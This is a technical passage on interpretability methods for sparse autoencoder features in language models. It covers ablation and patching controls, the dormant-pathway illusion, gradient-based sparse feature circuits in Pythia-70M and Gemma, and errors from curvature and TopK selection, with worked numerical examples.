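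The size of the step matters when the response is not linear. In the two-dimensional example, halving "Dallas" lowers the later feature by 0.3, and removing "Dallas" lowers the later feature by 0.6. Subtracting twice the contribution of "Dallas" lowers the later feature by only 0.8, because the later feature reaches zero. A small step measures local sensitivity, which gradients also estimate, while full ablation measures the effect of removing the earlier feature entirely. For one pair of features in GPT-2, the *Causal Graphs* study multiplied the earlier feature by a range of factors and found an almost linear response with a single jump. Full ablation was therefore a fair guide to smaller changes for that pair, but other pairs need to be checked separately.

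### Activations the model never produces

An edit can produce an unnatural activation even when it gives every feature a natural strength. Suppose two features always have equal strength, so the model produces (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Ablating the first feature at (2, 2) gives (0, 2). Both values occur in normal runs, but never together, and training did not determine how later layers should respond to the combination.

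*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the set that the model naturally produces for the intended class of inputs. Divergence is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. But it undermines a claim about the model's normal mechanism if it activates a "hidden pathway", meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind but affects behaviour after the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that keeping the error term does not prevent this.

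Several controls help to separate the possible causes of an effect:

- **Unedited reconstruction.** Running the model on the SAE's reconstruction, with no feature changed, shows how much the loss of the error term does by itself. If the method keeps the error term, an edit with f′ = f should change nothing, and any change reveals a bug.
- **A random direction of equal length.** This shows how the model responds to any disturbance of that size.
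- **Another feature active on the same token.** Removing an equal amount of it tests whether the effect is specific to the chosen feature.
- **Other outputs.** Recording tokens and features that should not respond shows whether the edit caused general damage.

The random direction is the weakest of these comparisons. In Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 0.02 (1/√2304). A random edit therefore mostly overlaps little with the directions that later layers use, whereas a feature's direction is more likely to overlap with them. If editing the feature has a larger effect than the random edit, that shows the direction matters, but the feature's label could still be wrong and the edited activation could still be unnatural.

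### Features that predict but do not control

An early warning came from models small enough for researchers to know what they had to compute. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages, then trained SAEs on the first layer's output. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with each operator written before its arguments, so a model has to track how many expressions are still missing. Menon and colleagues found a feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed.

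They then fixed this feature on every token at its largest absolute value, the negative of that value, or zero. If the model used the feature as a counter, this should have made it stop too early or too late. On the four sequences they report, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model produced the correct number at every setting. In a model trained on a simple fragment of English, fixing an adjective feature at various strengths did not visibly change the parts of speech in the output or how grammatical it was.

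Menon and colleagues ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction without restoring the error term, so the model could not have taken the count from that term in the edited runs. Other features may have carried the count, or the feature may have been a by-product of a count stored elsewhere in the activation. The null result is evidence against the simple interpretation of the feature but does not show which alternative is correct. Menon and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on how they trained the SAE, and proposed adding a causal objective to its training.

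### Ablating features for single tokens

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested single-token features, which are active mainly on one vocabulary item, such as "Manhattan", and its variants. Ablating such a feature should lower the model's logit for that token, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

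They analysed 3.9 million features from six models and three families of SAEs, but ablated only the single-token features, at most 328 per layer. At each position where a feature was active in 4,096 text sequences, they subtracted its contribution, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in the token's logit. They compared these changes with those from ablating other features of similar average strength. The change was significantly more negative than in these controls in 178 of 208 layers.

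| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit | Features whose token keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
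| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

A token "keeps its rank" if its rank number at the edited layer at most doubles, with some allowance for tokens that already rank near the top. Cho and colleagues measure this rank with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into token scores as if it came from the last layer.

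The effects are reliable but mostly small. A logit change of −0.0024 lowers the token's odds against any other token by about 0.24 per cent, if the other token's logit stays the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median change lowers them by 31 per cent. Effects also varied by token type, averaging −0.522 for numbers and −0.063 for content nouns.

The matched controls had almost no effect, but this comparison may be too easy because some of them may have been inactive where Cho and colleagues measured them. SAE features are off on most tokens, and ablating a feature that is off changes nothing. Cho and colleagues also ran a harder comparison, using ordinary features whose directions were as close as possible to the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers tested. But in layer 1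 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average effect was −1.908 for single-token features and −1.318 for these controls, even though the controls' directions were less aligned with the token's embedding. Much of the effect in that layer seems to come from removing something in the embedding's general direction.

The result also covers only one way the model might depend on this feature. The feature is usually active where the token has just appeared, while the logit measures the model's tendency to output the same token next. A later layer might use the "Manhattan" feature to predict something about New York, and this test could miss that.

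In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, the average change in the final logit grew from −0.020 for features in the first quarter of the layers to −0.262 for those in the last. But disruption of later layers' logit-lens readings was about seven times larger for features in the first quarter than for those in the last. This may be partly because early features have many more layers after them, if the measure is summed across layers. Still, a feature can have strong edges to other features and little effect on the output, so a graph should record both kinds of effect.

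Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role depends on the SAE family, and they describe LlamaScope features as locally redundant because tokens often keep their rank after ablation. The comparison with LlamaScope is weak because they tested that family only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, and the other families on different models. "Redundant" also fits Llama 3.1 8B poorly, since ablation lowered the final logit more there than anywhere else.

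Comparisons within one model are more informative, and they show that the size of an edge depends partly on the dictionary. For the token "al" in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, ablation lowered the logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK, an SAE that keeps the largest strengths across a batch of tokens. In layer 1 of the same model, the average change was −0.152 for TopK SAEs with 25 active features and −0.036 for those with 100. When fewer features are active, each one accounts for more of the activation, so removing one is a larger edit.

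### More features, smaller individual effects

Sarkar and Deka studied how features' effects on the output change as a dictionary grows. They used SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ranging from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. They counted how many features in each SAE were active on at least a small share of the text, and how many had an estimated effect on the output above a fixed threshold.

| | Smallest SAE | Largest SAE | Growth |
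|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
| Active features | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Features above the effect threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

One explanation is that a larger dictionary divides the same influence among more features. If a feature with an effect of 1 splits into four with effects of 0.25, the count of features above a threshold of 0.3 drops from one to zero, although the model has not changed. The measured count fell from 328 to 171 before rising again at larger sizes. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to splitting, but they could not test it directly.

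The count of 328 follows from the threshold, which Sarkar and Deka set so that exactly 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary would pass. Calibrating the threshold separately for Gemma 2 9B gave 328 again for the same reason. The growth rate also depends on the threshold. With the threshold at a tenth of the chosen value, the number of features above it grew by a factor of 21.4, faster than the number of active features. Their pre-registered test required growth below tenfold for at least four of five thresholds, but only three met that requirement, so it failed. The gap between the two growth rates therefore holds only for strong effects.

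The scores are gradient estimates, and their agreement with direct interventions depended on the type of intervention. Their rank correlation was 0.84 with activation patching, 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation, the last of which was not distinguishable from zero. A feature that ranks highly by one kind of intervention may not rank highly by another. The counts also do not identify the directions that a model uses. In an artificial model with 50 known causal directions, none of the SAEs recovered any of them, even by a lenient standard.

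### The dormant-pathway illusion

An intervention can have a large, specific effect in the expected direction and still lead to a wrong account of how the model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when a researcher patches one direction of an activation. The first section used an example with three coordinates, but the problem can occur with only two.

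Suppose an activation has two coordinates, d and m, and the output equals m. On natural prompts, d is either −1 or +1 and m is always 0. Here d is disconnected, because it varies without affecting the output, and m is dormant, because the output depends on it but it never varies. The activation therefore contributes nothing to any difference in output between these prompts.

A researcher now patches the prompt with d = −1 along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, using the prompt with d = +1 as the source. The source state's component along v is 1/√2 and the original state's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2v = (1, 1). The state moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1.

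| What the patch replaces | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only d | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only m | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The part along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The part along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal patch uses the natural variation in d to give m a value it otherwise never takes. A researcher who saw only the fifth row might conclude that the model stores the relevant variable along the diagonal.

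Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small. When a sentence begins with Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 had no significant role, but Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal in its neurons using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction that, when patched, changes the output as intended.

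They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, "Mary", over "John", where 100 per cent means no preference on average. Patching the learned direction reduced the preference by 46.7 per cent, but patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased it (−8 per cent on the same measure). The layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations cannot affect the output. Removing the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions cut its effect to 13.5 per cent. If the model had been using a signal in the learned direction, removing a part that cannot affect the output should have made little difference.

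Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credited the examples with advancing the field. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of Makelov et al. (2023), published as Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

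The two-dimensional example shows why the definition is open to dispute. Let p = (d + m)/√2 and q = (m − d)/√2, which is the same state in rotated coordinates. The output is then (p + q)/√2. On natural prompts, p and q both vary and both feed the output, but their contributions always cancel. In these coordinates, patching p looks like an ordinary intervention on one of two opposing causes. The equations do not determine which description is right. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small example. They argue that in a real MLP layer the architecture favours one description, because the output weights determine which directions are disconnected. They also argue that it would be implausible for so many layers to contain pairs of signals that cancel exactly.

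*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) avoids part of this dispute by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models, so that the correct answer is known. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt. After a successful intervention, the test holds later units within the range they show in natural runs with the same output and measures how much of the effect disappears. It separated successes that used the wrong mechanism from genuine ones with a score of 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result holds only for pathways that show up as unusual activity in individual units. On a gender task with such pathways present, 81 to 100 per cent of successful interventions using DAS-trained directions depended mainly on them, so optimising for an effect tends to find hidden pathways when they exist.

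### Comparing a direction with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use the whole-state patch as a reference, because it involves no training and transfers exactly what the model computed at that place. Let Δ be the difference between the source and original states, and let w be the gradient of the output. To first order, patching along a direction u of length one has the effect

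(w · u)(u · Δ)

and the effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remainder pushes the output back. In the table above, the two diagonal effects are 1 and −1, and the whole-state effect is 0.

The largest effect that a single direction can have is

½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|)

which is more than the whole-state effect unless w and Δ point the same way. In the example, w = (0, 1) and Δ = (2, 0), so the maximum is 1, and the direction halfway between them reaches it. A training objective that rewards larger effects favours such directions whether or not they represent a variable that the model uses.

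Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two kinds of patch in six models with up to one billion parameters, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. DAS, trained with the usual objective, had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of them. In one film review, patching the whole state at a verb produced 9 per cent of the effect of switching the entire input, while patching the learned direction produced 86 per cent. Most of the difference at that verb disappeared when they fixed the model's attention patterns at their normal values. Training the direction to match the whole-state effect instead removed most of the excess DAS effect across all sites, which indicates that the excess came mainly from the usual training objective.

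Patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state without the direction being illusory. Makelov and colleagues also learned a direction in the residual stream and gave separate evidence that the model uses it. Patching that direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for patching the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the learned direction corresponds to the variable. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside the effect of patching the learned direction. If the whole-state effect is not above zero, a positive effect from the learned direction should not count as evidence that the model uses that location.

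### When SAE directions are exposed

An ordinary SAE is less exposed than DAS because its training doesn't optimize for the effect of an intervention. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested another method that doesn't optimize for this effect, taking the difference between the average activations of two classes, and found that its total effect was about 0.88 times the whole-state effect. But an SAE direction can still combine a disconnected part with a dormant one. If d and m rise together in some other kind of text, a feature along the diagonal describes that text well, and it may also activate on prompts where m is always 0.

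Ablation can then produce a false effect too. Suppose the state is (1, 0) and the SAE assigns the diagonal feature a strength of 1/√2. The feature contributes (½, ½), which leaves an error term of (½, −½). Ablating the feature while keeping the error term gives (½, −½), so the output falls from 0 to −½, although the original state contributed nothing to the output. Running the unedited reconstruction as a control would reveal the problem, because the reconstruction is (½, ½) and already changes the output. But if a second feature supplies (½, −½) instead of the error term, the reconstruction is perfect and this control can't detect the problem. Patching in the whole state from a prompt with d = −1 would still show no effect.

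A researcher who picks the features with the largest measured or estimated effects from a dictionary of thousands tends to get directions that both vary between the prompts and overlap with directions that affect the output. DAS optimises for this combination directly. The dictionary limits the search to a fixed set of directions, but a larger dictionary offers more chances to find an unsuitable one. Steering a feature to a strength it never reaches on similar prompts is also risky, because it can activate a dormant direction even if the researcher did not choose the feature for its effect.

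SAEs trained on the neurons inside an MLP layer are more prone to the illusion, because many directions there don't affect the layer's output. A researcher can test for it by removing the part of the feature's direction that doesn't affect the output and repeating the patch, as Makelov and colleagues did. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion, but it has no equally simple test, since every later layer may use it.

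## Estimating a whole graph from gradients

Testing features one at a time is impractical for a whole graph. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings, attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has only six layers. Their reported averages add up to about 1,900 active features per token. On a ten-token prompt, ablating each feature separately would take about 19,000 runs of the model. Each run would also measure the ablated feature's effect on every later feature, but only the total effect. Measuring how much one feature affects the output through another would take a further run for each pair, and there are roughly 1.5 million pairs of an earlier and a later feature at a single token position.

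Using gradients avoids most of these runs, because backpropagation computes the output's gradient with respect to every feature in one backward pass. Marks and colleagues build sparse feature circuits by using gradients to select the important features and then the edges between them.

### Adding the features to the computation

Backpropagation gives gradients only for quantities used in the computation, and the model computes its activations without using SAE features. Marks and colleagues therefore replace each activation x, while the model runs, with the sum of its features, bias and error term ε. This sum equals x, so the output stays the same, but the features' strengths and the error term are now part of the computation. Each node of the graph is one feature or one error term at one token position.

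The software computes the error term ε as x minus the reconstruction, so ε would cancel any change a feature makes to the reconstruction, and every feature's gradient would be zero. To prevent this, Marks and colleagues treat ε as a constant when computing the gradients of features. For gradients of earlier nodes, they make the backward pass skip the SAE, which keeps these gradients exact.

### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

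Suppose a node has the value a on the original prompt and a′ on a second prompt. Attribution patching approximates the effect of patching the node by the gradient at the original value times the size of the change:

∇ₐm · (a′ − a)

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many nodes there are. With a single prompt, setting a′ to zero estimates the effect of ablation. Guo and colleagues used this kind of estimate when they found that gradients predicted the effects of ablations better than observational scores did.

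The approximation assumes that the gradient stays constant throughout the change. Suppose the output is max(0, f − 0.45) and patching raises f from 0 to 1. The true effect is 0.55. But the output is flat at f = 0, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching predicts no effect.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. Marks and colleagues use ten:

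(1/10) · (sum of ∇ₐm at αa + (1 − α)a′ for α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9) · (a′ − a)

In the example, the ten points are f = 1.0, 0.9, …, 0.1. The gradient is 1 at the six points above 0.45 and 0 at the other four, so the estimate is 0.6.

Integrated gradients can't cover all the nodes in a single backward pass, because moving one node along its path also changes the nodes that depend on it. The compute required therefore grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model. Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact patching on 30 prompts. Attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, and the model was small enough to make them practical.

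### Scoring the edges

After estimating each node's effect, Marks and colleagues keep the nodes whose absolute effect exceeds a node threshold. They then score the edges between them. For an earlier node u and a later node d with nothing in between, the score is

∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u′ − u)

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to d, the middle one is how strongly d responds to u, and the last is the change in u. Their product estimates the part of u's effect on the output that passes through this edge. An edge stays in the graph if its absolute score exceeds an edge threshold.

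The residual stream needs a correction. A feature there can reach a residual-stream feature one layer later directly, by staying in the sum, or through the attention and MLP outputs in between. The gradient ∇_u d includes all of these routes, so Marks and colleagues subtract the indirect ones:

∇_d m · (∇_u d − Σ ∇_w d · ∇_w-by-u) · (u′ − u)

where the sum runs over the nodes w in between, and ∇_w-by-u is the response of w to u.

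The earlier equations T = 0.8D and A = 0.5T + 0.1D show how this works. Let "Dallas" (D) and "Austin" (A) be features in the residual stream before and after a layer, let "Texas" (T) be a feature in that layer's MLP output, and let the output be m = 2A. Ablating "Dallas" changes D from 1 to 0 and m from 1 to 0. The edges get these scores:

| Edge | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" to "Texas" | 1 × 0.8 × (−1) | −0.8 |
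| "Texas" to "Austin" | 2 × 0.5 × (−0.8) | −0.8 |
| "Dallas" to "Austin" | 2 × (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8) × (−1) | −0.2 |

The path through "Texas" carries −0.8 of the effect and the shortcut carries −0.2, which add up to the total of −1.

These scores depend on the chosen output. If "Dallas" strongly affected a feature for country music that had no influence on m, the edge between them would score zero. One feature can therefore influence another even when a sparse feature circuit has no edge between them.

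The scores also depend on how the researcher combines prompts. If all prompts follow one template, Marks and colleagues average the scores separately at each position. Otherwise they sum each feature's scores over all positions in a prompt before averaging, so each feature appears only once in the graph. Averaging can connect features that do not work together on any single prompt. Marks and colleagues saw mixtures of mechanisms when they grouped text automatically and built thousands of circuits from the groups. In one group, which looked like a single behaviour until they examined its circuit, the model predicts "to" before a verb. One feature promotes "to" after words that take an infinitive, such as certain verbs, and another promotes it after the object of a verb or preposition.

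### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four sentence structures. The two prompts in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and the output m compares the model's probabilities for two verb forms.

| Structure | Example prompt | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | likes / like |
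| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | do / does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | has / have |

To evaluate a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value at that position and measure how much of the model's preference survives:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every node has its average value. A circuit with a preference of 0.42 has a faithfulness of 0.21 if the full model's preference is 2 and the empty circuit's is 0. Completeness is the same quantity computed for everything except the circuit. A value near zero means the model cannot do the task without the circuit.

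Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

Comparing circuit sizes favours features because a single error node can contain a whole 512-dimensional vector, and Marks and colleagues note that counting it as one unit is unfair to neurons. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely reduced the circuits' faithfulness, while removing those from the attention and MLP outputs reduced it less. The result for completeness is stronger because it held even when they left all the error terms in place. Later work on neuron circuits has revisited the size comparison.

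Marks and colleagues also left the first layers out of their faithfulness measurements. They began ablating at layer 2 because features in earlier layers mostly respond to specific words, and the test sentences used different words from the ones used to build the circuits. The scores therefore measure how well a circuit carries information forward from layer 2, but not how the model first recognises a noun as singular or plural.

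Marks and colleagues chose a high node threshold for agreement across a relative clause to get a circuit small enough to interpret. They describe two pathways in the resulting 86-node circuit. In one, features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that mark the clause boundary help move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model has to choose the verb. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares more than 85 per cent of its features with this one, which suggests that the model treats the two structures similarly.

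This circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, meaning that on its own it reproduces about a fifth of the model's preference, so the explanation is at best partial. The other four-fifths may still take the same route. If a later feature needs two inputs at once, leaving out one of them removes the whole effect, even though the circuit contains part of the right mechanism. The larger circuits explain more but are harder to interpret, and Marks and colleagues base their account of the two pathways on the small one.

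### A larger model

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, adapted the method to Gemma 1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. Their prompts give examples such as "hot → cold, big → small", and the model must complete the next pair. Circuits of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6, and disabling a task required ablating several hundred nodes. They searched only layers 10 to 17 out of 18, partly because the gradient estimates were worse in earlier layers.

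Kharlapenko and colleagues found features that detect a task and others that carry it out. Detection features are active mostly on the answers in the examples, such as "cold", and execution features mostly on the arrows, where the model has to produce an answer. To test the connection directly instead of relying on the gradient estimates, they ablated the detection features while holding the attention patterns fixed, and the matching execution features became substantially weaker. The connection was unusually weak for two tasks, identifying people's professions and turning verbs into "-ing" forms. For the other tasks, this is evidence that the detection features influence the execution features, although the test could not measure any influence that works by changing where the model attends.

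### Editing a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to change what a classifier relies on. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Their method, SHIFT, builds a circuit for the classifier and ablates the features that a person judges irrelevant to the intended task. They judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant.

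They tested the result on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. In the table, "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
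| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After the edit, the classifier barely relied on gender, even though Marks and colleagues made the edit without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. For comparison, they used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating those features gave the same 88.5 per cent accuracy for profession but a lower worst-group accuracy of 62.9 per cent. This is good evidence that the human judgements about the features were accurate.

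The edit's success is much weaker evidence for the edges, because SHIFT ablates nodes and never uses the connections between them. It would have worked equally well if every edge had been wrong. Ablating a feature removes its influence along every path. To test a single path, a researcher could ablate an early gender feature while holding a later one at its normal strength. If the graph is right about the path between them, holding the later feature fixed should remove the part of the ablation's effect that the graph assigns to that path.

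### Errors from curvature

A gradient estimate is wrong if the output does not respond in a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into two parts:

exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the node's activation and H contains the second derivatives of the output, which measure how the gradient changes. For example, if m = a + a² and a patch raises a from 0 to 1, the exact effect is 2. The gradient estimate is 1, and the second-derivative term adds the missing 1.

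Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from later parts of the network rather than from the patched component, such as the nonlinear response of a patched neuron. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature produced errors of over 750 per cent, worse than leaving it uncorrected.

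Computing the second-derivative term for the whole network takes one additional backward pass. Zhang and Wang divide the term's size by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 0 suggests the estimate is accurate, while a score near 1, as in the example, means the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can then correct only the unreliable estimates. For large patches, splitting the change into smaller steps reduces the error further. In Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced it by up to 82 per cent.

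The errors can also be concentrated in a few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 account for 80 per cent of the error on test prompts. Each component's error on those prompts correlates strongly with its error on the calibration prompts, so a few exact interventions can show where the gradient estimates are likely to be inaccurate.

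### When the set of active features changes

Zhang and Wang assume that the output varies smoothly, and they leave SAE selection rules to future work. A TopK SAE does not vary smoothly, because a feature's strength jumps to zero when another feature pushes it out of the top k. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies how often this happens and how it affects a graph.

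Li considers two SAEs in adjacent layers and computes a table of derivatives,

W = EJD

D contains the directions of the earlier features, J the derivatives of the layer in between, and E the directions that the later encoder reads. Each entry of W gives the rate at which a later feature's score, its strength before selection, changes with an earlier feature's strength. Multiplying an entry by the change in the earlier feature's strength predicts the change in the later feature's score. The standard graph, as Li calls it, adds these predicted changes to the later features that were already active and leaves all others at zero.

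Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 2 has three features, and ablating an earlier feature lowers the score of "capital" by 0.05:

| | "Texas" | "capital" | "city" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Strength before | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Score after | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| True strength after | 0.90 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |

"City" now has a higher score than "capital" and takes its place. The standard graph predicts that "capital" falls by 0.05 and nothing else changes, but "capital" actually falls by 0.50 and "city" rises by 0.48. Li measures the error as the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes, divided by the length of the true change. Here it is 0.66/0.69, or 0.95, so the prediction is hardly better than predicting no change, which scores 1.

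A second-derivative correction would not help predict the jump. The strength of "capital" falls in a straight line until its score drops below 0.48, so its second derivative at the starting point is zero.

Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move for the feature to enter or leave the active set. In the example, "capital" and "city" each have a margin of 0.02 in size, and the intervention moves "capital" by more than that. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, including inactive ones, and then selects the top k again. This gives the right answer in the example. Selecting again is necessary because applying the old cutoff of 0.50 to the new scores would switch "capital" off without switching "city" on.

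Such changes are common. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, ablating one feature changed the next layer's active set in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. The main pair selects only 16 of 32,768 features, so some inactive features are usually just below the cutoff. When the active set changed, the features that entered or left accounted for an average of 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in strengths.

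On the main pair, from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739 after an ablation, compared with 0.121 for the margin graph. The errors almost disappeared for smaller interventions, falling to 0.017 and 0.010 when Li reduced a feature's strength by only 10 per cent.

The problem is much smaller for ReLU SAEs because a feature's strength reaches zero gradually. On a ReLU pair, the median errors after ablation were 0.075 for the standard graph and 0.022 for the margin graph. That pair comes from a set of SAEs that Marks released, trained with the same penalty, batch size and number of steps as those in the sparse feature circuits study. Jumps in the active set are therefore unlikely to have caused large errors in the agreement circuits, but they could affect similar graphs that use TopK SAEs.

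The margin graph did slightly worse than the standard graph when Li ablated all 16 active features in the main pair at once, with an error of 0.670 against 0.631, because the layer's response to such a large change is far from linear. Integrated gradients with five steps, followed by a new selection, reduced the error to 0.124.

For two adjacent layers and a single position, gradients may not save time. On a fast graphics processor, building the margin graph and predicting 48 interventions took 10.3 milliseconds, while recomputing the layer exactly for all 48 took 2.9 milliseconds. Exact recomputation was still faster at 768 interventions, the largest number tested. Someone who wants to know how a few features affect the next layer can therefore measure the effect directly. The case for gradients is stronger when the graph spans many layers and positions.

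### Better predictions of features, worse predictions of the output

Li also tested whether predicting the features more accurately helps to predict the model's output, using a subject-verb agreement task and the same pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M. For each intervention on a layer-3 feature, Li inserted the predicted feature strengths at layer 4, ran the rest of the model and compared the resulting change in verb preference with the true change. The test covered 4,893 interventions whose true effect was large enough to be worth predicting.

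| Strengths inserted at layer 4 | Mean error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact strengths | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

The margin graph and the exact strengths both did worse than predicting no change, because Li kept the error term from before the intervention in every case, whereas in the model the error term changes too.

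In the example with three features, suppose the directions are perpendicular and the encoder reads along them, so that the activation before the intervention is (0.90, 0.50, 0.48). The SAE keeps "Texas" and "capital", which leaves an error term of (0, 0, 0.48). The intervention changes the activation only slightly, to (0.90, 0.45, 0.48), but the SAE now keeps "Texas" and "city" and leaves the 0.45 along "capital" unexplained.

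| | Features | Error term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state after the intervention | (0.90, 0, 0.48) | (0, 0.45, 0) | (0.90, 0.45, 0.48) |
| Standard graph with the old error term | (0.90, 0.45, 0) | (0, 0, 0.48) | (0.90, 0.45, 0.48) |
| Margin graph with the old error term | (0.90, 0, 0.48) | (0, 0, 0.48) | (0.90, 0, 0.96) |

The margin graph predicts the features perfectly, but combining them with the old error term removes "capital" entirely and counts "city" twice. The standard graph predicts the wrong features but still produces the right activation, because it leaves out both the swap and the change in the error term, and these two mistakes cancel out.

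In the real SAEs, too, the contribution to the reconstruction from features that switched on or off changed more than the activation did. The median ratio was 1.25 to 1.72, and the change in the error term cancelled the excess. A feature can therefore switch on at layer 4 mainly because the SAE has divided up a nearly unchanged activation differently. An edge that correctly predicts this describes a real effect on the SAE's features, but that effect may have little to do with how the model chooses a verb.

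The test covers one task and one pair of SAEs. Li had planned a second task, continuing a repeated sequence of words, but Pythia-70M preferred the right continuation on only 44 per cent of the trial prompts, below the 70 per cent Li had required in advance.

The same problem affects longer paths. Li predicted features two layers later by predicting the features in the middle layer and passing only their decoded change to the next one. The median error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.996 even with the exact feature strengths in the middle layer. Passing the change in the whole activation through both layers reduced the error to 0.053. A path of features alone can lose most of the effect because it omits changes in the error term. Sparse feature circuits include error nodes that can carry this part of the effect, but nobody can interpret these nodes as concepts.

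### Graphs from different training runs

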